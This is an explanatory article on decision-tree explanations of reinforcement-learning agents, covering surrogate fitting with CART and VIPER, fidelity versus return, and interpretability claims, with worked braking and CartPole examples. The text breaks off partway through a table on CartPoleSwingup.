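# Decision-tree diagrams as explanations of learned agent behaviour

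## What a tree diagram of an agent's behaviour shows, and why people use it

A decision tree is a hierarchy of tests that leads every input to exactly one outcome. Statisticians have used such trees for decades to sort cases, for instance loan applicants into creditworthy and not creditworthy. A tree can also describe the behaviour of a learned agent, such as a program that has learned by trial and error to drive or play a video game. The tests are then about the agent's situation, and the outcomes are its actions. A person can use the diagram to look up what the agent does and under which conditions.

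People want a tree diagram because most agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) store their behaviour in a neural network, which is hard to inspect directly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) attributes this difficulty to the network's thousands to millions of parameters, which interact in complex, non-linear ways.

### An agent and its tree

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The situation at one moment is the state. A list of numbers describes the state, and each number on the list is a feature; for a vehicle, speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle are two obvious ones. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, or in mathematical terms a function from the set of states to the set of actions. As it acts, the agent collects rewards, numbers that the designer has attached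 to good and bad events, and their total over one run of the task is the return. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return. (Many papers count later rewards for less than early ones, by a discount factor, but the idea is the same.)

Take a vehicle with two actions, brake and accelerate. It brakes if its speed is high. Otherwise it brakes if an obstacle is near, and otherwise it accelerates. If "high" means above 50 km/h and "near" means less than 20 m away, figures chosen only for illustration, the tree looks like this:

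```
              speed > 50 km/h?
              /              \
            yes               no
            /                  \
         BRAKE        obstacle < 20 m away?
                        /            \
                      yes             no
                      /                \
                   BRAKE            ACCELERATE
```

Each question in the drawing is a split: one test in the tree, usually whether a single feature lies below or above a threshold. The end points are the leaves, and each carries an action. A path is the sequence of test results from the top of the tree to one leaf, and it reads as an if-then rule. This tree has three paths and so three rules:

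1. If the speed is above 50 km/h, brake.
2. If the speed is 50 km/h or less and an obstacle is less than 20 m away, brake.
3. If the speed is 50 km/h or less and no obstacle is less than 20 m away, accelerate.

The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, here two.

To use the tree, a reader starts at the top, answers the question for the current state, follows the matching branch and repeats until reaching a leaf, which gives the agent's action. After the agent acts, the reader starts again from the top with the next state. For example, a vehicle at 60 km/h brakes under rule 1. A moment later it has slowed to 48 km/h, and its next action depends on the distance to the obstacle. Each pass from top to leaf covers a single moment, though newcomers sometimes mistake the levels of the diagram for steps in time, as in a flowchart of a procedure.

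### What the form guarantees

Every state follows exactly one path through a tree, whereas in a loose collection of if-then rules, two rules can cover the same state and call for different actions, so a voting scheme is needed to settle the conflict. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and writes a tree's output as a sum over all its paths, in which each path counts as 1 if the state passes all its tests and 0 if not. Only one term of the sum is ever non-zero. Each path is a separate rule with its own leaf, so a reader can count the leaves to find how many rules there are to read. A shorter description may still exist. For example, rules 1 and 2 above can be combined as "brake if fast or if something is close".

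A reader can also search the whole tree for a forbidden action. For example, the vehicle might be required never to accelerate with an obstacle less than 20 m away. To check this, the reader looks at every leaf with the action ACCELERATE. There is only one, and the path to it requires that no obstacle is that close, so the vehicle always meets the requirement. This proof covers every combination of speed and distance, including those nobody has recorded. The same search can show just as quickly that a requirement is not met. The vehicle breaks the rule "Never accelerate above 40 km/h", because at 45 km/h on an empty road it reaches the ACCELERATE leaf.

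A computer can run the same search over a tree with thousands of leaves, and formal verification is the first benefit of trees that Topin and colleagues list. The search shows which action the agent takes in each state. Whether the vehicle ever hits anything also depends on how far it rolls after braking, so checking for collisions requires a model of the vehicle and the road as well as the tree.

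A tree can also compress a policy. The plainest way to write down a policy is a lookup table with one row per state, but the table grows with the task even when the behaviour stays simple. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world.) The agent moves through a chain of blocks, and its state is described by two features, the block number *m*, from 0 to *k*, and the position *x* inside the block. Block 0 holds three states (the start, the goal and a dead end) and each of the other *k* blocks holds two, for a total of 2*k* + 3.

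The agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. At position 0 of a block, *a* moves it forward and *b* leaves it where it is. At position 1, *b* takes it out of the block and *a* sends it back. The best policy is therefore to play *a* wherever *x* is 0 and *b* everywhere else. A tree can represent this policy with one test, whether *x* > 0, and two leaves. The tree stays that size however large *k* is, whereas a table of the same policy needs 2*k* + 3 entries, or about two quadrillion when *k* = 10¹⁵.

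The saving comes from leaving out the feature *m*, which has no bearing on the right action. Azeem and colleagues fitted the tree to three recorded state-action pairs from the smallest version of the task, *k* = 1, and it is optimal for every *k*. Their method of carrying a tree over from small versions of a task to large ones came close to the optimum in 13 of 21 benchmark cases. If the right action changes from state to state without any pattern in the features, a tree may need nearly as many leaves as the table has rows.

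The tree in the same example doesn't show how well the agent performs, which a reader might expect it to. Leaving any block but the last carries a 50% risk of ending in the dead end, so even the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5^(*k*−1). This probability is 1 for *k* = 1 and about one in a thousand for *k* = 11, but the tree is identical in both cases because it shows only which action the agent takes.

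### A tree that imitates the agent and a tree that is the agent

The braking diagram could have come about in two ways, and it would look the same either way. An engineer may have trained a neural network to drive, recorded its actions in many states and fitted the tree to those records. The tree is then a surrogate tree, which is a tree fitted to imitate another policy, and the network still controls the vehicle. Alternatively, the vehicle's computer may run the three rules directly, with no network involved.

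If the tree is the agent, each rule on the diagram is a fact about what the vehicle will do, and the proof about obstacles holds for the vehicle itself. When the tree is a surrogate for the network, the proof covers only the tree. The two might choose the same action in 98 of every 100 recorded states (this share is the tree's fidelity, and measuring it is part of fitting the tree). The diagram doesn't show which states make up the other two, and they may be ones in which the vehicle is slow and the obstacle is close. A reader of a surrogate can conclude only that the network mostly behaved this way in states like the recorded ones, and can treat each rule as a hypothesis to test on the network.

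A surrogate can mislead even when it matches the original system's decisions perfectly. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (explainable AI), Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank in a country of elves and ogres. The bank's secret system grants credit only to elves who earn more than 10 coins, and a regulator demands a surrogate tree as an explanation. In a sample of ten creatures, three of the six elves and two of the four ogres earn more than 10 coins. Two different trees reproduce the bank's decisions on this sample exactly, one splitting first on species and the other on salary. The standard fitting method picks the tree that splits first on salary, because that split separates approvals from refusals more cleanly.

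If the regulator caps the tree at one test to keep it simple, only the salary question remains. The leaf for high earners is labelled "creditworthy", since three of the five high earners got credit. The capped tree matches the bank's decisions on eight of the ten creatures. The other two are high-earning ogres whom the bank turned down, and the tree no longer shows that the bank refuses all ogres.

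Wilhelm and Zweig also prove that if a bank demands a favourable value on every attribute, and the attributes are statistically independent, the order of the tests depends only on the sample, with the attribute whose favourable value is rarest at the top. An operator who picks the sample can therefore pick the order. In a milder variant, the bank discriminates only among middle earners. Even if the regulator requires equal numbers of elves and ogres, up to half of the sample can be middle earners before species becomes the top question. The setting is stylised and concerns one-off yes-or-no decisions rather than an agent acting over time, but the reordering carries over directly. Moving the obstacle question above the speed question in the braking tree leaves the vehicle's behaviour the same in every state, so a question's height in the diagram is weak evidence of its importance.

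Topin and colleagues also object to surrogates, because a tree fitted afterwards can perform arbitrarily worse than the policy it imitates and can grow large by copying intricacies that were unnecessary in the original. They instead alter the task so that any policy the network learns is already a tree. Before each decision, the agent observes only the range in which each feature lies. It has extra actions that compare one feature with one value, and each comparison narrows a range but reduces the reward by a small fixed amount. When the agent takes an action from the original task, the ranges reset. The vehicle would take one penalty to establish that its speed is at most 50 km/h, another to establish that no obstacle is within 20 m, and then accelerate. Because each choice can depend only on the results so far, following both possible results of every comparison gives the complete tree.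 This tree describes the learned behaviour exactly, so the network is no longer needed.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, use mathematical optimisation to search directly for the best tree of a limited size, without a network. They also argue against imitation, because a small tree has few splits and, if trained to copy a complicated teacher, may use them to reproduce choices that earn no reward. It may then perform worse than a tree of the same size optimised for the return from the start.

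That is a good reason to make the agent itself a tree when there is a free choice. Often, though, somebody has already built a network and intends to keep using it, so the only tree available is a surrogate for the network.

### Three senses of "transparent"

Calling a tree "interpretable" or "transparent" can mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings, and its terms for them are now widely used. The paper covers models that predict labels from examples and sets reinforcement learning aside, but Topin and colleagues apply the same three terms to agents' trees.

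**Simulatability** is the property that a person can work out the model's output by hand in reasonable time. In the braking tree, for example, a speed of 48 km/h and an obstacle at 15 m give the answers no and yes, so the vehicle brakes. Lipton noticed that for trees, simulatability can refer to either the size of the whole tree or the length of a path, and the size can grow much faster than the length. A tree with ten tests on every path has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A person can make ten comparisons to find the action for one state, but can't consider all 1,024 rules at once. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let their agents' trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves before pruning them.

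Lipton concluded that decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is why Topin and colleagues claim simulatability only for "sufficiently small" trees, though they give no specific size. A person has to be able to contemplate the entire model at once, which becomes impossible past some size. Xiong and colleagues likewise make the claim for trees of bounded depth or leaf count, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of prediction methods, secures simulatability by limiting depth. A depth limit is easy to impose, but the definition of simulatability does not determine what that limit should be for a human reader.

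**Decomposability** means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a split with a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Whether a tree is decomposable therefore depends on the features it tests. If the braking tree tested "component 7 of the compressed camera image" instead of speed, it would still have two splits and three leaves, but its rules would be useless to a person. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which covers rules for assigning treatments to people, sets separate interpretability requirements for the model's structure and for the variables it tests. An agent that drives from raw pixels fails the requirement on variables, however small its tree is.

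**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. He points out that one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, while deep networks have no comparable guarantee. Later work uses the term differently. Topin and colleagues support it by noting that trees are verifiable, which is a valuable property, but of the finished tree rather than the learning algorithm. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies the term to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. In Lipton's sense, the method of Topin and colleagues does poorly, since a neural network does the learning and nobody can predict which tree will result. A claim that trees are "algorithmically transparent" may thus mean only that one can check them once they exist.

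### Readable in form, seldom tested on readers

In a decision tree, each state follows exactly one path, there are as many rules as leaves, and a search for forbidden actions can be complete. These are mathematical facts about trees that no experiment could overturn. The claim that people read tree diagrams correctly, or better than some other explanation of the same agent, is about people and needs experimental evidence. Lipton complained in 2016 that many papers proclaim interpretability "axiomatically", with no further argument.

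Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, citing Lipton and a 2014 article by Freitas. Lipton's paper is a conceptual critique that denies trees any intrinsic interpretability, and Freitas's subtitle calls his article a position paper, so neither is itself a human-subject study, though a position paper can report other people's experiments. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves to measure interpretability. They acknowledge that this measure is weak, because a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure attributes, and they call for controlled user studies to find out.

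Tests with people are expensive, which partly explains why they are uncommon. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), by Kohler and colleagues, acknowledges surveys that call for every belief about interpretability to be verified with users, but proposes replacing human evaluators with measurements of the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy. These measurements are sensible and inexpensive, but they don't show whether people understand the policy. *ReShap* (2026) is one of the exceptions. Its 50 participants had to infer a tree's action in states of the game Ms. Pac-Man, but because the test used a single tree and no rival explanation, it can show only whether people manage to follow that tree.

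## Building a tree from an agent's behaviour and checking the match

A surrogate tree begins with a record of what the agent did. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose the features that the tree may test, and give each a name that a person understands.
2. Run the agent and record each state together with the action the agent took in it.
3. Grow the tree one split at a time, so that its leaves separate the recorded actions.
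4. Limit the number of leaves, either by stopping growth at a cap or by pruning a larger tree afterwards.
5. Test the tree against the agent on states that the fitting did not use.

An engineer who trains the agent as a tree from the start can skip the imitation.

### Features and recordings

A tree can test only the features its maker supplies. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, therefore generated far more features than they needed. They began with eight simple operations for vehicles in a traffic simulator, such as reading a vehicle's speed, finding the next junction ahead and subtracting one speed from another. Chains of these operations, up to six deep, gave 308 candidate features. Each feature's chain gives it a plain meaning, such as the speed of the nearest vehicle approaching the next junction minus the vehicle's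 own speed. The fitting algorithm then uses only the features that help to separate the actions.

Recording is easy if the agent runs in a simulator. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs. But long recordings can contain few examples of the situations that matter. A vehicle on an empty road accelerates in almost every state, so a tree fitted to that recording may not include braking. Bewley and colleagues therefore rebalanced their data so that common actions did not heavily outweigh rare ones.

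Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) went further in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, building their tree only from states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. Their agent reroutes electricity through a simulated grid by switching connections. The filter reserves the tree's splits for situations in which the agent's choice matters, but leaves the tree with no data from states in which no line exceeds that threshold.

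They also recorded an agent that chooses its actions by probability, storing three random draws for each state. The same state can therefore appear with different actions, and a tree can't match them all because it gives only one action per state. Recording only the agent's most probable action would avoid these contradictions, but would hide how probable the other actions were.

### How CART grows the tree

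The standard fitting method is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. To see how it works, suppose the braking vehicle from the previous section has left these ten records (the numbers are invented):

| State | Speed (km/h) | Obstacle (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 90 | brake |
| 2 | 66 | 35 | brake |
| 3 | 61 | 12 | brake |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | brake |
| 5 | 54 | 25 | brake |
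| 6 | 45 | 14 | brake |
| 7 | 46 | 70 | accelerate |
| 8 | 38 | 40 | accelerate |
| 9 | 30 | 28 | accelerate |
| 10 | 22 | 55 | accelerate |

CART needs a measure of how mixed the actions are, and the usual one is the Gini impurity. If *p*ₖ is the share of states with action *k*, then

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

The impurity is the probability that two states drawn at random, with replacement, have different actions. It is zero when all the actions are the same. The table has six brakes and four accelerations, so its impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48.

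CART now tries every possible split. For each feature, it sorts the recorded values and places a candidate threshold between each neighbouring pair, usually at the midpoint. Ten different speeds and ten different distances give nine thresholds each, or 18 candidates in total. CART scores each candidate by the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by group size.

A threshold of 50 km/h, halfway between 46 and 54, splits the ten states into two groups of five. The faster five are all brakes, so their impurity is 0. The slower five contain one brake and four accelerations, so their impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. The weighted impurity is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, down from 0.48 before the split. The next-best candidate is a speed threshold of 41.5 km/h, at 0.17, and the best distance threshold reaches only 0.34. CART therefore puts the 50 km/h split at the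 top of the tree.

It then repeats the search within each group. The fast group is pure and becomes a leaf. In the slow group, the only braking case has an obstacle at 14 m and the nearest obstacle among the other cases is at 28 m, so a threshold of 21 m separates them. The result is the braking tree again, with three leaves.

However, the vehicle's real threshold was 20 m, and CART found 21 m. Any value between 14 and 28 m would have fitted the ten records equally well. A threshold in a fitted diagram is only as precise as the gap between the recorded values on either side of it. At 40 km/h with an obstacle at 20.5 m, this tree predicts braking, but the vehicle accelerates.

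CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later. Finding the best tree overall would require comparing a vast number of trees.

When the number of leaves is limited, the order in which they are split matters. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) always splits the leaf with the largest impurity multiplied by its number of states, and stops at a fixed number of leaves. The few splits available are therefore used where most of the disagreement is. Each leaf then gets its modal action, the one the agent took most often among the recorded states there. With a limit of two leaves, the slow group in the example would stay unsplit and be labelled ACCELERATE. The tree would match nine of the ten records and miss the one with an obstacle 14 m ahead.

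Gini impurity treats all mistakes alike, which doesn't suit some sets of actions. Vehicles in the simulator used by Bewley and colleagues have five levels of acceleration, and confusing two neighbouring levels is less serious than confusing the extremes. The researchers therefore weighted each pair of different actions in a node by the distance between the two actions. If every pair has a weight of 1, their measure is the same as Gini impurity. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, CART uses the variance as its impurity and the mean as the leaf's prediction.

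### Why the agent's own recordings can mislead

The recordings contain only the states that the agent's own choices led to. Suppose the vehicle always brakes in good time, so that no record shows it at 45 km/h with an obstacle 3 m away. If a tree that brakes slightly late takes control, it will sometimes reach that state. The tree gives an action for every state, but here the action comes from records of other situations. A bad choice then leads to states even less like the recorded ones.

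*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitator disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, its mistakes over a run of *T* steps can grow as fast as ε*T*², rather than ε*T*. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. Mistakes grow more slowly in most tasks, but in some they do grow with the square of the run's length.

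Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains the imitator on recordings of the expert. In each later round, the current imitator acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every state reached, and the next imitator trains on all the data collected so far. The training data therefore come to include the states that the imitator's mistakes lead to.

The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert can recover from a single wrong step with little loss. If one wrong step can ruin the rest of the run, the guarantee may be no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during its own runs. The imitator has no information about what the expert would do in a state that no run has visited.

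### VIPER, step by step

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account how much is at stake in each state. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and put the agent itself in control.
2. Carry out several runs, and label every state reached with the action the agent would choose there.
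3. Add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, giving states where a mistake is costly a higher chance of selection.
5. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART.
6. Put this tree in control and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, compare all the trees and keep the best.

The weighting in step 4 relies on the agent's estimate of what each action is worth. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and leaving all later choices to the agent. Write *V*(*s*) for the total if the agent makes this choice too. The weight of a state is

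weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

which is the cost of the worst possible action. For instance, if the vehicle is on an empty road, accelerating might be worth 100 points and braking 98, for a weight of 2. With an obstacle just ahead, braking might be worth 90 and accelerating 10, for a weight of 80. VIPER would draw the second state 40 times as often as the first, and CART would spend its splits accordingly.

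The weight is conservative because it measures only the loss from the worst action. If two actions are nearly equal and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight even though confusing the first two would do little harm. For agents that assign probabilities to actions but have no estimate of *Q*, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability instead.

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on the video game Pong, using seven features for the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the raw image. With 80 rounds of ten runs each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (384 tests and 385 leaves) that reached the perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. They say this is likely because VIPER prioritises accuracy in critical states.

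A tree with 385 leaves, or 769 nodes in total, is still far too large to take in at a glance, but it is small for automatic verification, which is what VIPER's trees were meant for. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later argued that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not offer the best possible performance for their size. VIPER has nevertheless become a common starting point, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents acting together.

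VIPER requires a way to query the agent for its action in any state and a setting, usually a simulator, where a half-finished tree can take control without doing harm. It therefore can't work from only a log of past behaviour. Some recent projects, including Ringer and Tokic's and *ReShap*, fit their trees only to the agent's own runs even when a simulator is available.

### A test with a known answer

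Checking whether a surrogate has found an agent's real rules is hard when the agent is a neural network, because nobody knows what rules it follows, if any. Bewley and colleagues avoided this problem by imitating a policy they had written themselves, a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features, which could in principle be copied exactly. The fitting algorithm received only the vehicles' behaviour and 308 candidate features, most of them irrelevant.

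They simulated 11 vehicles on five tracks with different layouts and collected 125,000 training examples. CART then grew a tree until every leaf was pure, and a pruning algorithm cut it back step by step to a single leaf. They chose the full tree and five pruned trees from this sequence for testing.

On new data, even the smallest of the five trees chose the right action more than 90% of the time on average, and the second smallest more than 95%. Supplying the six correct features in advance made a difference of less than a quarter of a percentage point for the full tree and the first two pruning levels, so the algorithm had performed well despite some 300 distractors.

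Next they put the trees in control of the vehicles and measured the mean time between failures, where a failure was a collision or a traffic jam that stopped all the vehicles. Each test consisted of 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps. Down to the fourth of the five pruning levels, the trees failed only once or twice per 100 runs on average. Some medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. Bewley and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that fewer leaves mean fewer changes of acceleration and so smoother driving.

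Two variations did much worse. One replaced the 308 features with a set that someone without knowledge of the task might plausibly choose, such as the distance, angle and heading of nearby vehicles, but included nothing about junctions. Accuracy fell, and the trees could not control the traffic. The other variation used only the smallest track for training, and the resulting tree failed on the other tracks. Training on the largest track alone gave a tree that generalised well, probably because that track provided a wider variety of situations.

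A second hand-written policy contained a continuous feedback rule that no finite tree can copy exactly. The trees' accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%, yet they still failed only three or four times per 100 runs. The results for both policies probably show the method under favourable conditions, because people tend to write rules in terms of features they can name, and networks trained by trial and error don't have this tendency.

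### Fidelity and return

Fidelity (how often the tree and the agent choose the same action) should be measured on states from runs that were not used to fit the tree, since a large enough tree can memorise its training data. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, the test set has 20,000 separate pairs.

A fidelity figure means little unless we also know how often the agent takes each action. If an agent accelerates in 95% of states, a single leaf marked ACCELERATE has a fidelity of 95%. In an extreme case from *ReShap*, a Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A one-leaf tree matches this agent perfectly, and the paper rightly treats the result as uninformative. Reporting fidelity separately for each action exposes this problem.

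Exact agreement is too strict a test when actions are continuous. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the squared difference and the correlation between the agent's motor commands and the tree's. It also reports how often the tree keeps a system balanced for 1,000 steps, and the tree's average return over 50 runs. The last two figures come from putting the tree in control, which measuring fidelity does not require.

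Two projects from 2026 show that fidelity and return can diverge widely. The agent in *ReShap* lands a simulated spacecraft in a task called LunarLander. It is a DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and takes the best. *ReShap* compares a tree with logistic regression, which picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the features. Dmitruka and Freivalds compare a tree of 100 leaves with a random forest, in which 100 larger trees decide jointly.

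| Agent | Imitator | Fidelity | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (*ReShap*) | decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| LunarLander (*ReShap*) | logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Power grid (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Power grid (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

The two trees have almost the same fidelity, but one earned less than half of its agent's return and the other earned nearly a quarter more than its agent. On the power grid, the forest agreed with the agent far less often than the tree did but earned almost the same return.

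The LunarLander tree agrees with the agent more often than logistic regression does, but it lands much worse. One reason may be that fidelity counts every state equally. A wrong engine command high above the ground may do no harm, while the same mistake just before touchdown can cause a crash. The tree's 22% of disagreements may include more of the states where mistakes do harm than the 27% for logistic regression.

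Fidelity and return are also measured on different states. *ReShap* collected its data from the agent's own runs, whereas the return depends on the states the tree reaches when it is in control. If the tree reaches states the agent rarely visits, it can perform badly there with little effect on the fidelity figure.

Finally, an imitator can outperform a poor agent by failing to copy some of its bad decisions, and *ReShap* counts this DQN among its weaker agents. Percentages also exaggerate such gains, because doubling a low return may take only a few extra points. All three explanations are consistent with the figures, but *ReShap* does not examine which disagreements caused the difference, so their relative importance is unknown.

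Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which matching the agent and earning reward conflict almost completely. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A hatch just before the left end leads down to a prize of, say, 300 points, and the right end has a prize of 299.5. The agent walks left and goes down through the hatch. The rule "always go left" agrees with the agent everywhere except at the hatch, but following it means missing the prize and earning nothing. Following the rule "always go right" earns 299.5, even though it disagrees with the agent at every step until the right end.

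Other papers report similar results. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7% fidelity outperformed the agent it imitated in RoadRunner, another video game. Ringer and Tokic's tree for LunarLander scored 233 on average, against 149 for the network it imitated, but their tree for a simulated two-legged walker scored 1,815 against its network's 3,917. They suspect that the LunarLander network was overfitted and that the walker's tree needs more leaves than they allowed.

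*ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is sensible for a tree that will replace the agent. But if the network stays in control and the tree is there to explain it, a higher return than the network's does not make the tree a better explanation, because the improvement comes from acting differently from the network.

The power-grid tree illustrates the difference. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested which features each policy depends on by shuffling one feature's values at a time and measuring the effect. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. They suggest several reasons for the tree's success: the network's training was incomplete, the network chose partly at random while the tree did not, and the training data concentrated on stressed states. The tree may well be the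 better controller, and its tests are in terms that grid operators use, but it is a misleading account of what the network responds to.

Fidelity therefore matters most for an explanation, and it helps to measure it both in the states the agent reaches and in those the tree reaches when it is in control, with the agent's actions taken as correct. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the tree is reaching states its data didn't cover. The test should also use the tree that readers will see. *ReShap* prints its trees cut down to a depth of three for legibility, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees.

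### Would the same diagram come out again?

A tree can pass all these tests even if much of its shape depends on which states happened to be in the table. In the ten-state example, the best split had a weighted impurity of 0.16 and the runner-up 0.17. If state 7 is missing from the table, the threshold of 41.5 km/h separates the remaining nine states perfectly, so CART stops after one split. The new tree has no question about obstacles. It brakes above 41.5 km/h and accelerates otherwise, even at 30 km/h with an obstacle 5 m ahead.

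Near-ties between possible splits occur in large datasets too, not just in sets of ten records. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) explain in *Approximation Trees* that if a small change in the data changes a split near the top, different states go into each branch, and every split below may change as well. They warn that many published surrogate trees may reflect the particular sample more than the model they are meant to explain.

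Their solution relies on the original model's ability to label any number of new examples. At each node they compare the best split with every alternative and estimate the probability that a fresh sample would have ranked the alternative higher. If the sum of these probabilities is too high, they generate more examples and try again. They need more examples when the splits are closer in quality. If 1,000 examples leave a 16% chance that a fresh sample would favour the second-best split, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,700 examples, or about four times as many if the gap between the two splits is half as wide. For near-perfect ties the number becomes impractical, so the procedure stops at a maximum and accepts the split that is ahead at that point.

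Zhou and colleagues worked with medical questionnaires and predictions of reoffending, and created artificial examples resembling the real ones. For an agent, recording more runs is safer, because an artificial combination of speeds and positions may be impossible.

A simpler check needs no new data. An analyst can sample the recorded runs with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all, then fit a new tree with the same settings, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The sample should consist of whole runs, not single states, because consecutive states are almost identical and would make the data seem more plentiful than they are. If VIPER produced the tree, the check should repeat the entire procedure with new random draws, because VIPER's own resampling adds more randomness.

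One can then compare the trees by counting how often the same features and similar thresholds appear in the top few splits, and by passing a fixed set of test states through all the trees and counting how often their actions agree. In the ten-state example, if each state is treated as its own run, about 59% of resamples lack state 6, state 7 or both, and in those a single question about speed separates the actions. The check would show that the obstacle question depends on these two records.

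If the diagrams differ but the actions agree, the trees describe much the same behaviour in different ways. Any of them can be used to look up actions, but nobody should read meaning into the order of the questions. Disagreement about the actions is more serious, and the states where it occurs show where to collect more data. Zhou and colleagues add that a tree that makes the decisions itself accurately shows how it makes them, even if chance affected its structure, so only a tree meant to explain another model has to be reproducible.

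## Reading the tests on the branches and the actions at the leaves

A tree that makes the decisions itself is the best kind to practise reading, because each path describes how the agent actually behaves. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained such trees for a range of small tasks and printed two of them, the simpler of which balances a pole.

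### A tree with four paths

In the CartPole task, a pole stands on a cart that can move left or right. The agent earns one point for every time step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The Farama Foundation's simulator documentation, *Cart Pole*, lists four features: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and its angular velocity (how fast and which way it is turning). The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or pushing it right with the same force.

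Pushing the cart to the left makes the pole swing to the right, and vice versa. Anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand knows the consequence: to save a falling pole, move towards the side it is falling to. With the thresholds put into words, the tree looks like this:

```
                  pole turning left?
                 /                  \
               yes                   no
               /                      \
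      pole leaning left?        pole leaning left?
         /         \               /         \
       yes          no           yes          no
       /             \           /             \
     LEFT          RIGHT       LEFT          RIGHT
```

If the pole leans left and is turning further left, the agent pushes left, which swings the pole back towards upright. If it leans right and is turning further right, the agent pushes right for the same reason. On the other two paths, the pole leans one way but is already turning back, and the agent pushes towards the side it leans towards, which speeds up the return.

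The cart's position does not appear in the tree. Leaving the screen ends the run, but the tree has no rule that steers the cart away from the edge. It still balances the pole.

On all four paths in the diagram, the agent pushes towards the side on which the pole leans, so the top question seems to make no difference. Vos and Verwer describe the two branches below it as "almost equal", and the difference must lie in the exact angles at which they switch from LEFT to RIGHT. Suppose that a pole turning left has to lean more than 1° to the right before the agent pushes right, and a pole turning right has to lean at least 1° to the left before it pushes left (both figures are invented). If the pole leans further than that, the direction in which it is turning doesn't affect the push. Within 1° of upright, the agent pushes in the direction in which the pole is turning, which slows the pole before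 it swings past. The top question would then matter only in this narrow band, but a well-balanced pole is likely to be there much of the time. Describing the lean only as "left" or "right" makes the tree easy to remember, but here it leaves out the only states in which the top question matters.

### What only the whole diagram shows

In a harder version of the task, CartPoleSwingup, the pole starts out hanging below the cart, and the agent must swing it up before balancing it. The reward depends on how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to the centre of the screen. Vos and Verwer's tree for this task is much larger, and they concede that it may be too large to interpret completely. They could still make sense of parts of it. The first tests cut the cart's position at −0.897 and 0.912, which creates three regions:

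| Cart position | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| −0.897 or less (left) | Pushes right, unless the cart is moving left and the pole leans far left and is turning left. Then it pushes left. |
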